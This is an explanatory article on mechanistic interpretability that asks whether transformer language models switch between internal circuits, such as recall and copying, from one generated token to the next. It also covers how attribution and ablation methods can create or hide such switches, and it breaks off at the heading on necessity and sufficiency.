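# Evidence that language models switch internal mechanisms mid-generation

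## What a switch of mechanism would be

A language model is a neural network that takes text and computes, for every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. To produce an answer, software picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Training sets the network's weights, the numbers used in its calculations, and they stay the same throughout an answer, but different parts of the network may still determine different tokens. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a network's behaviour through its internal parts, have reported several cases in which one set of parts seems to produce one token of an answer and a different set the next. Judging these reports requires knowing what the parts are and what would count as a change among them.

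### One generation step

A *generation step* is one forward pass of the model, which runs through the network's layers once, from first to last, and yields the probabilities for the next token. The input to that step is the *prefix*, which consists of the prompt and all the tokens generated so far. Steps must run one after another because, as *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains, each chosen token becomes part of the input for computing the next one.

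The models in this literature are transformers. A transformer holds a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, for each token position in the prefix, and every layer adds something to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total the *residual stream*. For one position, the total after layer ℓ is

x(ℓ) = x(ℓ−1) + a(ℓ) + m(ℓ),

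where a is the output of that layer's attention heads and m the output of its MLP layer. After the last layer the model turns the vector at the newest position into one score per vocabulary token, and the scores into probabilities.

*Attention heads* carry information from one position to another. A head computes a query from the vector at the current position, and a key and a value from the vector at each position up to and including the current one. The better a position's key matches the query, the more weight its value gets. The head multiplies the weighted mix of values by another matrix and adds the result to the stream at the current position. A head "attends" to a token when it gives that token's position a large weight. GPT-2 small, a 2019 model used in much of this research, has 12 layers of 12 heads each. An *MLP layer* (for multilayer perceptron) is a set of neurons that processes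 each position separately. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) bases its method on this difference. Only attention moves information between positions, so blocking it shows where information has to travel.

A position can attend only to itself and to earlier positions, so its keys and values don't change as the text grows. Software therefore stores them in a key-value cache. *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025) describes how, at each step, the model typically computes queries only for the newest token and applies them to the stored keys and values of everything before it. The cache saves time without changing the order of computation. Work done early in a text remains available later. For example, an attention head can use what an MLP layer added at the fourth token forty steps earlier.

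The weights fix how a head computes its queries and keys, but the result depends on the text. In the notation of Elhage and colleagues, a head's attention pattern is softmax(xᵀW_QᵀW_K x), where softmax turns scores into weights that add up to one. The matrices W are constant. The x is the current content of the stream, and it differs at every step, so a head that attended to a name at one token may attend to a comma at the next and contribute almost nothing to the prediction. Neurons in the MLP layers, too, respond strongly to some inputs and hardly at all to others. A computer program with an if-statement is a fair comparison, since its code never changes and yet two inputs can run different lines. The comparison fails in one respect. An ordinary transformer runs every head and every neuron at every step, and only the size and direction of their contributions vary. (Mixture-of-experts models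 do leave out parts of the network for a given token.)

### Recall, copying and induction heads

A *mechanism* is a set of components and the rule they carry out together. A *circuit* is the specific heads, neurons and connections that implement a mechanism.

*Parametric recall* means producing information stored in the weights during training. For example, a model can continue "Beats Music is owned by" with "Apple", a word that does not appear in the prefix. Geva and colleagues traced how GPT-J and the 1.5-billion-parameter version of GPT-2 do this. Early MLP layers add attributes of the company to the vector at the last token of the subject, here "Music". Information about the relation, ownership, moves to the last position in the prefix. Attention heads in the upper layers then extract the matching attribute from the subject's vector, a step the researchers observed in about 70% of the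 predictions. Because attention heads take part in recall, the common shorthand that assigns recall to MLP layers and copying to attention heads is only roughly right.

*Context copying* means producing a token by reading it from the prefix. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied sentences that name two people and then repeat one of the names. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", GPT-2 small predicts "Mary". The circuit that does this has 26 attention heads. A few in the last layers, called name mover heads, attend to "Mary" from the end of the sentence and raise the score of the name they attend to. Other heads detect that "John" occurs twice and turn the name movers' attention away from it.

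*Induction heads* copy by a narrower rule. They find an earlier occurrence of the current pattern and raise the score of the token that followed it. After "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", an induction head raises the score of "sat". *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes a pair of heads in different layers. The first writes information into each position about the token before it, so the position of "sat" contains the information that "cat" came before. The second, which is the induction head proper, starts from the latest "cat", finds the position containing that information and raises the score of the token there. Olsson and colleagues identify induction heads by their behaviour on repeated sequences of random tokens, which a model can't predict from memory of ordinary text.

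### Three grades of change

Suppose a model receives "The author of Hamlet is" and writes "Shakespeare. The play takes place in Denmark. Few works have done more for the fame of Shakespeare." If the name is a single token, the first "Shakespeare" has to come from the weights, since the prefix does not contain it. Two sentences later, the name is in the prefix, so the model could either recall it again or copy it.

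The difference between two steps may be only a **change of input**, in which the same components apply the same rule to a longer prefix. Early MLP layers added information about the author to the representation of "Hamlet" while the model processed the prompt. The cache still holds the result, and the heads that extracted the author the first time extract it again. The attention weights will differ a little because they are spread over more words. Any two steps differ in some such way, so a shift in the model's internal state is weak evidence of anything more. *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026) reports that certain generated phrases, such as ones about recalling something, accompany shifts in the model's internal representations. That finding is compatible with all three grades.

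In a **change of balance**, the same circuits are active at both steps, but their relative causal contributions differ. In the Hamlet example, recall still raises the score of the second "Shakespeare", but copying now raises it more. This is a borderline case, because copying could not contribute to the first "Shakespeare", when the name was not yet in the text. If the prompt had already mentioned Shakespeare once, the case would be clearer, because both circuits would contribute something at both of the model's mentions.

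A **change of circuit** is the only grade that fully counts as a switch. From one step to the next, the model stops needing some components and starts needing others. In the Shakespeare example, disabling the recall components would prevent the first mention of the name but not the second, and disabling the copying heads would do the reverse. This pattern is called a double dissociation. Part of it is guaranteed here, because copying cannot be necessary for the first mention, when there is no name to copy. It remains open whether the model still needs recall for the second.

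Showing that a model can do without a mechanism, however, doesn't show that the model wasn't using it. Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, found two copying routes that work in parallel, one that copies token by token and one that copies whole words by their meaning. When they disabled the heads of the first route in Llama-2-7B, the model could no longer copy nonsense strings, but it copied English words as well as before. Disabling the second route also left English copying intact. A researcher who disabled one route at a time on English text would conclude that neither mattered. Wang and colleagues found a similar problem in GPT-2 small, where backup name movers take over the copying only after someone has disabled the regular ones.

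Two different lists of components can also describe the same mechanism. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) ran an automated circuit search on a single copying task, varying how common the tokens were, and obtained 75 circuits from five models. The circuits differed in their connections, but connections selected for only one token-frequency range helped 81 to 97% as much on the other ranges as on their own.

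A finding about retrieval heads shows how hard the grades can be to tell apart in practice. These heads attend to a token in the context as the model reproduces it, and *DySCO* (2026) puts them at under 5% of all heads. In *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic* (2026), Lin, Li and colleagues hid a random string in a long document, asked five models to repeat it and recorded which heads acted as retrieval heads at each step. In Llama-3.1-8B, about 13 of 1,024 heads did so at each step on average, and 238 did so at least once. The overlap between the sets at consecutive steps (heads in both sets divided by heads in either) was 0.28, and it ranged up to 0.51 in the other models. Masking each step's own retrieval heads did far more damage than masking the same number of heads chosen at random or from a fixed list of the usual retrieval heads.

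The components change here while the rule, copying the next piece of the string, stays the same. The masking results don't settle whether this is a change of circuit. By definition, a retrieval head attends most to the token the model is about to write, so removing those heads was always likely to hurt most, and the comparison did not include the heads of a neighbouring step. The overlap results suggest that nearly all of the heads active at a typical step come from the same hundred or so. Lin and colleagues argue that these heads lie largely outside any fixed pool, because their overlap with the 100 highest-ranked heads was only 0.12, but 13 heads that all belonged to a list of 100 would score just 0.13. A shifting balance within a common pool fits these numbers at least as well as a series of new circuits.

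### Steps, layers and populations of prompts

Many of the stages that papers describe occur within a single generation step. When Geva and colleagues blocked attention from the last position to the relation words, the probability of the right answer fell by 35 to 45%. Blocking attention to the subject cut it by up to 60%, and the critical layers for the subject came later in the network than those for the relation. The model thus draws on the relation first and the subject second, but it does both in the single forward pass that produces "Apple", so their order across layers doesn't show what happens at the next token.

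Positions need more care because they correspond to generation steps. Researchers often use teacher forcing, feeding the model a fixed text and reading its prediction at each position. Since no position receives information from later ones, the predictions are the same, apart from rounding, as if the model had written the text itself. In the sentence about Mary and John, the heads that detect the repeated name are active at the second "John", and the name movers are active at the last word. If the model had written the sentence, the first group would have been active several steps before the second, and later heads would have read the result from the cache. The circuit behind "Mary" therefore spans more than one forward pass, and comparing two steps only at the newest position will miss the earlier part of it.

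Experiments usually average over many prompts, which can hide differences in the mechanisms those prompts rely on. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, mixed addition problems with questions about which object is in which box. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, each task had its own circuit, and neither circuit worked for the other task. They scored −0.17 and 0.12 there, on a scale where 1 means that the circuit alone matches the full model. A search over the mixture nevertheless returned a single circuit, which scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the boxes, so its good scores concealed the two mechanisms. Prompts that seem to belong to one task can also rely on different mechanisms. Rai and colleagues compared 136 pairs of task variants, which differed, for instance, in sentence structure or the number of people named. In only 43 pairs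 did each variant's circuit also work for the other. In another 86 pairs, only one of the two circuits worked for both variants, which could mean that the mechanisms partly overlap rather than being separate. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) reports that even changing the order of two names changes the circuit in GPT-2, with one head performing the same function from different incoming signals.

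Bayat Makou and colleagues produced the clearest contrast by training small transformers to respond to a single token at the start of the prompt, which indicated whether to copy from the prompt or give an answer memorised in training. In six of the models, disabling the attention heads in the upper three of four layers impaired copying but not recall of memorised answers, while disabling the MLP layers there had the opposite effect. This is what a change of circuit should look like, except that the change occurs between prompts rather than within a single text.

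Suppose that over 100 texts like the Hamlet example, recall accounts for an average of half the effect at the second mention. The model may use both circuits equally in every text, or it may recall in fifty and copy in the other fifty. The average is the same in both cases, so we can distinguish them only by following each text from its first mention to its second.

### Why the distinction matters

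An explanation traced at one token may not hold for the next. Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, points out that each generated token is first an output and then an input, so explaining one next token and explaining the whole answer are different tasks. Suppose the model named the wrong author. A trace at the first mention would lead to the stored fact, and an engineer might correct the weights there. But if the later mentions are copies, that correction won't fix them in a text that already contains the wrong name, and a trace at the second mention would lead to the copying heads and miss the source of the error.

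To save memory, some systems keep the full cache only for attention heads that matter on average. *PeekKV* (2026) finds that retrieval heads matter most on tasks dominated by looking things up in the context, but that other heads also play major roles in other tasks. A selection made in advance can therefore discard heads that a particular answer needs. Lin and colleagues see the same risk within a single answer, since a head that is idle at most steps may be necessary at one.

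## How attribution methods can show a switch that did not happen

Much of the evidence for a switch starts with *attribution*, which scores how much each input token or internal component contributed to a prediction. A researcher can compute these scores at every generation step and see whether they change. *Democratizing Advanced Attribution Analyses of Generative Language Models with the Inseq Toolkit* (Sarti, Feldhus and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a model receives "To innovate one should" and writes "think outside the box". The word "innovate" has a score of 0.7 when the model writes "think", but only 0.15 when it writes "box", where most of the credit goes to the words just before. It looks as if the model chose an idiom for its meaning and then switched to completing it from memory.

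The model may have switched mechanisms, but these scores don't prove it. The scores for each generated word add up to about 1, so "innovate" had to lose some of its share once the generated words gained any. The probability of the chosen word also rose from 0.5 to 0.99, and many measures of influence shrink when a model is nearly certain. Both effects can change the scores even if the model uses the same mechanism at every step.

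### Four ways to compute a score

Gradient methods measure how sensitive a prediction is to small changes in the input. For a language model, the input consists of embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the bottom of the network. Integrated Gradients, the method that Nguyen uses throughout, starts from a baseline such as an all-zero embedding, moves in a straight line to the real input and adds up the gradients along the way:

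A_i = (x_i − x₀,i) ∫₀¹ ∂f(x₀ + α(x − x₀))/∂x_i dα

Here x is the real input, x₀ is the baseline, and f is the quantity to explain, often the chosen token's *logit* (the raw score that softmax turns into a probability). If f is smooth enough, the attributions add up exactly to f(x) − f(x₀), a property called completeness.

Perturbation methods remove part of the input and run the model again. Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions*, write the score of token s for the prediction of word w as

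m_w(x) − m_w(x¬s)

where m_w is the model's output for w and x¬s is the input without s. This measures the effect of a removal directly, but each removal costs another run of the model.

Attention-based scores are cheaper, because they reuse weights that the model has already computed. The simplest version averages the weights over all heads, which works for some models and fails badly for others. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, developed a version called AT2 that learns how far to rely on each head. The score of source i, which can be a token or a sentence, is

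τ_i = Σ_ℓ Σ_h θ_ℓh · Attn_ℓh(i)

where Attn is the attention that head h in layer ℓ pays to the source, averaged over the generated tokens under study, and θ is the head's coefficient. To learn the coefficients, Cohen-Wang and colleagues hid random selections of tokens from the model, 32 times for each of 2,000 examples, and fitted θ to the effects on the probability of the answer. AT2 then did about as well on new texts as methods that need dozens of ablations for each one.

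However, the coefficients are the same at every step. If a head with a high coefficient carried the subject's name forward at one step and a head with a low coefficient carried it at the next, the subject's score would fall even though the model depended on the subject as much as before.

The fourth family produces a diagram instead of a list of scores. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, train a substitute for a model's MLP layers, a *cross-layer transcoder*. It imitates their output with features, units that are often easier to interpret than neurons and of which only about a hundred are active at each token position. Ameisen and colleagues then record the attention patterns that the original model produced on a given prompt and hold them fixed. This makes the direct effect of one feature on another linear, so the edge from feature s to feature t has the weight

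A_s→t = a_s · w_s→t

where a_s is the activity of the first feature and w_s→t is the combined strength of all the linear paths between the two. The resulting *attribution graph* leads from the words of the prompt, through features, to one predicted token.

### Shares of a growing prefix

Suppose the subject of a sentence always adds 2 points to the logit of the right continuation, and each generated token adds 1. At the first step, the subject accounts for 100% of the contribution. After four generated tokens, the total is 6 and the subject's share is 2/6, or 33%. A chart of these shares would appear to show the model switching from the subject to its own text, although the subject's effect has not changed.

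Raw contributions avoid most of this problem. ALTI-Logit, the method of Ferrando and colleagues, splits the logit into the amounts that each input token adds or subtracts. In their example, one intermediate vector adds 10 points to the logit and another adds 4. Half of the first vector and a quarter of the second come from the word "upon", which therefore contributes 5 + 1 = 6 points. These amounts don't have to add up to a constant, so in the illustration above the subject's contribution would stay at 2 points. But the proportions in which tokens mix inside each vector do add up to 1, so a longer prefix can still lower a token's score at that stage.

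Attention weights also add up to 1 over the prefix, but this normalisation is part of the model's calculation. When a head spreads its attention over more tokens, it takes less from each of them, unless their value vectors are larger. A decline in attention is therefore a real change in what the head does, though it may result only from a change in input.

### Generated tokens as outputs and inputs

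Whether generated tokens should receive credit depends on the question being asked. Nguyen proposes that every attribution come with an *Attribution Contract*, which specifies the score to explain, what to hold fixed, the output, the process that generates the text and the features that can receive credit. In one of Nguyen's examples, a model translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". If all earlier tokens can receive credit for "noir", much of it goes to "Le chien est", because these words help predict what kind of word comes next. If the researcher holds the French words fixed, so that they stay in the input but cannot receive credit, most of it goes to "black". Both results are correct, but it would be a mistake, which Nguyen calls the *self-attribution fallacy*, to take the first as evidence that the prompt didn't matter.

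Nguyen measured how much it matters whether attribution includes the model's own generated tokens, using OLMoE-1B-7B, a mixture-of-experts model, on 120 factual questions with answers of up to 16 tokens. On average, the generated tokens received 29% of the credit, the question 25%, and the system prompt 10%. The remaining 36% went to formatting tokens, many of which carry no content. When Nguyen excluded the generated tokens, about half of the five highest-ranked prompt tokens changed. The 29% is an average across generation steps, and the share is always zero at the first step because no generated text exists yet. In any model that makes some use of its own text, the share will rise after that step.

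When a summary contains an invented detail, the source document may have influenced that detail indirectly, by leading the model to write the words before it. An attribution map may trace the detail to those words and attribute almost none of it to the document, which makes it easy to wrongly conclude that the model switched mechanisms.

Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, developed a method called CAGE to follow such indirect influence. (Its graphs connect tokens, whereas those of Ameisen and colleagues connect internal features.) CAGE first uses an existing attribution method to score all the earlier tokens, in the prompt and in the answer, for each generated token. It sets negative scores to zero and divides the rest by their sum, so that each generated token's incoming scores add up to 1. Then it passes the credit of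 each generated token back to the tokens that influenced it. If the matrix A holds the direct scores, the total influence is

Y = A(I − A)⁻¹ = A + A² + A³ + …

where A² contains the influence that passes through one intermediate token, A³ the influence that passes through two, and so on. The sum ends after a finite number of terms because a token can only influence later ones.

In the illustration with the subject, two thirds of the second generated token's attribution goes to the subject and one third goes to the first generated token. The first token's attribution goes entirely to the subject, so CAGE reassigns that third to the subject, whose share returns to 100%. The same happens at every later step, so the false switch disappears.

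CAGE can also hide a real switch. It makes the prompt's scores add up to 1 at every step, so they cannot show that the model depends less on the prompt than before. Suppose a model recalls who wrote *Hamlet* when it first writes the name, then copies the name when it writes it again. CAGE would trace the second mention through the first to "Hamlet" in the prompt, and would credit the same word if the model had recalled the name both times. CAGE also removes negative scores, which hides further differences because a token that suppresses a wrong continuation gets no credit. Walker and Ewetz accept this loss because negative scores make the totals unstable as they pass through the graph. They describe CAGE as an abstraction for tracing influence rather than a direct account of the model's internal computation.

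### Targets, baselines and saturated probabilities

Attributions at two steps explain two different outputs. A formula from Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026), in *Jacobian Scopes*, makes this explicit. They define the influence of token t as

Influence_t = ‖vᵀJ_t‖

where J_t describes how small changes to the token's embedding would move the model's final vector, and v is the direction of movement that interests the researcher. To explain the logit of a particular word, v has to be that word's own vector in the output matrix, so each new target brings a new v. The choice of target can change the ranking even when the model has run only once. Liu and colleagues traced a LLaMA-3.2 model's prediction that a person was "liberal" to the word "Columbia" and the prediction "conservative" to "the South".

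In the *Hamlet* text, the two mentions of "Shakespeare" make a better comparison than "Shakespeare" and the full stop after it, because the target is the same name both times rather than a fact and a punctuation mark. Another option is to explain the difference between two logits, such as those for "has" and "have" after "A report about the Impressionists", which removes whatever raises both equally. Even then, the result can depend on the attribution method. For this sentence, ALTI-Logit identified "report", the noun that determines the verb form, as the main reason GPT-2 small preferred "has". Token removal and two gradient methods did not, and they disagreed with one another.

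The choice of baseline, which defines what it means for a token to be absent, can also create differences between steps. Nguyen replaces embeddings with zeros, Walker and Ewetz use end-of-sequence tokens, and Cohen-Wang and colleagues block all attention to the token. With Integrated Gradients, the baseline affects the total attribution, which should equal f(x) − f(x₀), where x₀ is the baseline. A common word such as "the" may have a high logit even for a blank input, which leaves less to attribute to the prompt than for a rare name, whose logit is probably low. The prompt would then seem to matter more for the name than for "the", partly because of how the model responds to a blank input.

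The path from the baseline to the real input can also cause errors, because it passes through embeddings that correspond to no text, and in a mixture-of-experts model these can activate different experts. Nguyen found that the attributions in OLMoE missed the total they should have added up to by a median of 56% with 20 points along the path, 121% with 50 and 47% with 200. Using only the experts the model chose for the real input reduced the error to 37% with 50 points and 17% with 200. A difference between two generation steps would have to be large to stand out against errors of this size.

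Saturation affects any method that measures changes in probability. If removing a component lowers the target's logit by 2 and leaves all other logits unchanged, the target's odds are divided by about 7.4. A target probability of 0.50 at one generation step would fall to 0.12, while a probability of 0.99 at another step would fall only to 0.93. A researcher comparing these changes in probability would conclude that the component mattered about six times as much at the first step, even though it had the same effect on the logit at both. Using log-probabilities doesn't solve the problem, since the log-probability falls by 1.43 at the first step and 0.06 at the second.

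This pattern is common in generated text because the first word of a name or an idiom is often uncertain and the rest is nearly certain, as with "think" and "box". It therefore appears where a researcher might look for a switch from choosing a phrase to completing it. Cohen-Wang and colleagues convert probabilities to log-odds before fitting AT2, which removes the distortion in the example above. For OLMoE, Nguyen found a rank correlation of only 0.57 between token scores based on the logit and those based on the log-probability, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

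Raw logits can also mislead, because adding the same number to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged. A component can therefore raise the target's logit without making the target more likely. Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026), in *Every Component Is a Lookup*, correct for this by measuring how much a component raises the target's logit relative to the vocabulary average.

### What an attribution graph leaves out

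Even a short prompt can produce an attribution graph with millions of edges, so researchers prune it. Ameisen and colleagues usually remove about nine tenths of the nodes and lose about 20% of the behaviour that the graph explains. They keep the parts with the most influence on the output at one token position, so the graphs for two steps are pruned separately. A component just above the cut-off at one step and just below it at the next will seem to have dropped out of the computation.

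The cut-off for keeping a component in the graph can also change between steps. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) builds graphs from MLP neurons and by default keeps a neuron only if its score exceeds 0.5% of the summed logits of the five most likely next tokens. Suppose a neuron scores 0.3 at two steps. If the five logits add up to 50 at the first step, the cut-off is 0.25 and the neuron stays. If they add up to 70 at the second, the cut-off is 0.35 and the neuron is dropped, even though its score is the same. Arora and colleagues treat a neuron that is missing from a graph as unobserved there, which is safer than treating it as inactive. A researcher comparing two steps could take every component that appears in either graph and look up its score before pruning at both steps.

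Errors in the substitute model are harder to correct. When Ameisen and colleagues used their largest transcoder for an 18-layer model, the substitute agreed with the original on the most likely next token for only 50% of test prompts, excluding prompts on which the original was wrong or at least 80% confident. To study a particular prompt, they add the difference between the real MLP outputs and the transcoder's outputs back in as *error nodes*, so that the final outputs match exactly. An error node has no incoming edges, so the graph can't show what caused it. If the transcoder imitates the recall of a fact well at one step and poorly at the next, features for the fact will dominate the first graph and error nodes will dominate the second, even if the original MLP layers worked in the same way both times.

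Ameisen and colleagues point out that matching a model's outputs exactly doesn't guarantee matching its mechanisms either. They test their graphs by changing the activity of features and checking whether the original model responds as the graph predicts. The responses generally match the predictions, with some deviations.

Because the attention patterns are fixed, the graph shows what information the heads moved between positions but omits what made them attend there. Ameisen and colleagues gave the 18-layer model the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which it completed with "DAG". In the graph, "National" has hardly any influence on the result, and they suspect that the word acts mainly by directing attention. Copying relies heavily on this kind of influence. For an induction head, the graph includes the copied token but omits the match that led the head to it. A component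 that guides attention at two steps, but also contributes directly to the output at one of them, might therefore appear in the graph for only that step.

Later work has addressed this gap. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) explains attention patterns through pairs of interacting features and adds these explanations to the graphs. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* presents a method that identifies the signals behind a head's attention in a single forward pass, without a substitute model.

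### Components that compensate for damage

Ablation, the removal of a component's contribution, avoids many of these problems because it changes the model and measures the result. But removing one component can change what the others do. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found that ablating one attention layer during factual recall caused another layer to compensate. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which disables random units during training and so might be expected to encourage redundancy.

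The backup name movers in GPT-2 small are one example of such self-repair. *Copy Suppression* (2023) examines what else happens in that model after an ablation of the three main name mover heads. If a later component c contributes x_c to the result before the ablation and y_c afterwards, its share of the repair is

(y_c − x_c) / Σ_i (y_i − x_i)

with the sum running over all later components. Two *negative heads* account for 39%. These heads normally lower the score of names that earlier heads have raised, so when the name movers stop raising the right name, the negative heads have less to counteract. A good part of the repair therefore comes from heads that merely suppress the answer less and never had a backup role.

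Self-repair also occurs on ordinary text. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measures the direct effect of every attention head in Pythia-1B over a million tokens, which is the amount the head directly adds to the logit of the right token. It compares this with the change in that logit after an ablation that replaces the head's output with its output on a different text. Without repair, ablating a head with a direct effect of 1 would lower the logit by about 1. For many heads in the later layers, the logit falls by less than the direct effect but still falls, so the repair is incomplete.

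Suppose a head adds 1 point to a logit at each of two consecutive steps, but when the head is ablated, later components restore 0.2 points at the first step and 0.8 at the second. Ablation would then lower the logit by 0.8 at the first step and 0.2 at the second. The head would seem important at one step and almost dispensable at the next, which is half of the pattern that defines a change of circuit. The Pythia results can't rule this out because they average each head's self-repair over many tokens, which hides how much it varies between neighbouring steps. Measuring the head's direct effect alongside the ablation would reveal the discrepancy, and ablating the later components suspected of compensating together with the head would show whether they were responsible.

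### What a faithfulness score establishes

Researchers often defend an attribution method by testing its *faithfulness*. They usually delete inputs in order of their scores, highest first, and record how quickly the probability of the original output falls. A method passes if removing the inputs it ranks highest lowers that probability the most.

CAGE does well on such tests. Walker and Ewetz combined it with five existing attribution methods and compared each combination with the method's usual version, which ignores influence through generated text. They deleted sentences from the prompt and scored the results on two measures. CAGE scored better in all 40 comparisons on two datasets, one with questions that require several steps of reasoning and one where the model must repeat some of the facts in the prompt. It also scored better in all 40 on mathematical word problems. The average improvements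 were 11% and 16%, although some were tiny, such as a change from 0.185 to 0.184. The paper's abstract reports a 40% gain, which is the average on a different measure, *attribution coverage*. This measure is higher when a method spreads credit evenly over the relevant sentences of a word problem. CAGE scored better on it in 17 of 20 comparisons.

These results support the claim that CAGE finds the parts of a prompt that matter for an answer. They provide little evidence about mechanism, because the test deletes only prompt sentences and leaves every head and neuron intact. For example, Feucht and colleagues found two copying routes in Llama-2-7B. Deleting an English word from the prompt would remove the word that both routes copy. An attribution that traced the answer entirely to this word would be perfectly faithful, but it would not show which route the model had used or whether it had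 switched between them.

Different checks on the same attribution can also disagree. Nguyen's attributions for OLMoE were far from adding up to the right total, yet they ranked tokens better than a random order for 91% of targets when the test deleted tokens and for 78% when it restored them one by one. The size of the error correlated only weakly with success on the two tests (rank correlations of −0.26 and −0.22), so completeness is a poor guide to faithfulness.

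Scores for internal components bear more directly on mechanism, but they can mislead in the same way. Chen and colleagues developed a method that traces credit backwards through a model's heads and MLP layers. In models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters, its scores for how strongly components interact predicted the damage from ablations well, with rank correlations of 0.72 to 0.96 within layers. But when they traced the name-copying task in GPT-2 small, components in the first layer received a lot of credit whether or not the prompt contained the task. They noticed this only because they also ran matched prompts without a repeated name. On those prompts, known members of the circuit in layers 2 to 6 appeared among the contributing components 30 to 70 percentage points less often, while first-layer components appeared about as often as before. Chen and colleagues compare the first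 layer's role to a constant term in an equation.

Comparing attribution scores between two generation steps requires a matched control, such as a text with the same length and target word but no reason to expect a switch. If the scores shift just as much in the control, the shift is not evidence of a new mechanism.

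## How to test for a switch at one generation step

Attribution can suggest which components a model used, but only changing the model can show that it needed them. To confirm a switch, a researcher has to show that the model needs circuit A but not circuit B at generation step t, and B but not A at step t+1. Suppose a model writes "The author of Hamlet is William Shakespeare", with each name a single token. It might recall the author from the title when it writes "William" (step t), then complete a familiar name from "William" alone when it writes "Shakespeare" (step t+1). Suppose also that a circuit search has found two sets of components, A for recall and B for completion.

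### Setting up the test

The experimenter first has to fix the text. If the model writes freely, disabling A at step t may make it write "Jane" instead of "William", and it will probably continue with "Austen". A would then seem necessary for "Shakespeare", even though disabling it had only changed the prefix. Teacher forcing prevents this by keeping "William" in place whatever the model would have written. The text should still be one that the intact model writes on its own, because an unnatural text may activate mechanisms that ordinary generation doesn't use.

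Next, the researcher chooses the target tokens. Consecutive tokens are rarely the same word, but the researcher can compare each with an alternative of the same kind. At step t, the score is the logit of "William" minus the logit of "Jane". At step t+1, it is the logit of "Shakespeare" minus the logit of "Austen". The alternatives come from a second text, "The author of Emma is Jane Austen", which should have the same number of tokens as the first.

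The researcher then disables each circuit at each step, which makes four interventions. Ablation replaces a component's output with zero or an average, while activation patching replaces it with the output from the second text. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) generally recommend patching because it can change one property of the input while holding the others constant, and it tends to keep the model closer to its normal internal states. The choice can greatly affect the result. In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), a circuit search on a code documentation task returned 98 connections when it used activations from corrupted prompts and 177 when it used zeros, and the larger circuit performed worse. Zeros did not cause this problem on an induction task.

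However, patching finds only components that respond to the difference between the two texts. If the second text were "The author of Emma is William", the completion circuit would process the same first name in both runs. Patching that circuit would change nothing, even if the model depended on it completely, so the choice of texts alone would produce half of a double dissociation. The two texts therefore have to differ in everything that either circuit is supposed to use, which here means both the title and the first name.

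Effects should be measured in logits because probabilities saturate. *A Implies B* (2024), a study of logical reasoning, rescales logit differences to keep the score's magnitude between 0 and 1. Rescaling makes steps easier to compare, but it can also create a difference between steps with equal raw effects. The same 2-point effect is half of the intact model's preference when that preference is 4 points, but a fifth when it is 10. Reporting both the raw and the rescaled numbers is safer.

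A control with random components shows how much damage any intervention of the same size would do, but "the same size" is hard to define. In *When Every Choice Is Correct*, Huang and Liu (2026) studied how Qwen3-4B picks a number within a range, and found one MLP neuron that strongly influences how often the model picks 17. They compared it with 100 random neurons whose output weights were equally large. None raised the probability of 17 by more than 0.003. But a neuron with large weights may be almost inactive, so that removing it has little effect. In a later test, they chose a control neuron that wrote a similar amount to the residual stream. On the original prompts, changing the selected neuron shifted the log-odds between 17 and 23 by 0.636 on average, while changing the control shifted them by 0.060. Over all the prompts, the control's effect still went in the predicted direction in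 20 of 36 trials, so the direction of an effect is much weaker evidence than its size.

Finally, the researcher repeats the test on prompts that played no part in choosing the components. When Huang and Liu asked for a number between 1 and 40 in new wordings, disabling the neuron they had chosen made the model answer 17 in 77% of replies, up from 2%. Their more detailed account of how the neuron's effect passes from one digit to the next was harder to check, because only one of twelve new wordings met their conditions for testing it.

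### What the results would look like

The numbers in the table below are invented. Each is the fall in the logit difference after the researcher disables one circuit at one step. Suppose that disabling random components of the same size never lowers the logit difference by more than 0.3.

| Disabled circuit | Step t: "William" over "Jane" | Step t+1: "Shakespeare" over "Austen" |
|---|---|---|
| A (recall) | 4.0 | 0.1 |
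| B (completion) | 0.2 | 5.0 |

This is a double dissociation, the pattern that defines a change of circuit. Both rows are necessary because the first alone could mean that "Shakespeare" is so easy to guess after "William" that no damage to the model at step t+1 would matter. The second row rules that out, because disabling B at that step makes the prediction much worse.

The two small numbers need the most scrutiny because self-repair can hide a component's contribution. Disabling A and B together at step t+1 is a useful check. If the fall is 9 points instead of roughly 5, A was able to partly replace B.

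A change of balance would look more like this:

| Disabled circuit | Step t: "William" over "Jane" | Step t+1: "Shakespeare" over "Austen" |
|---|---|---|
| A (recall) | 3.0 | 1.2 |
| B (completion) | 1.1 | 3.4 |

Circuit A still matters more at step t and circuit B at step t+1, but all four numbers are well above 0.3, so the model depends on both circuits at both steps. Reporting only the most important circuit at each step would hide this difference between the two tables.

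### Necessity and sufficiency

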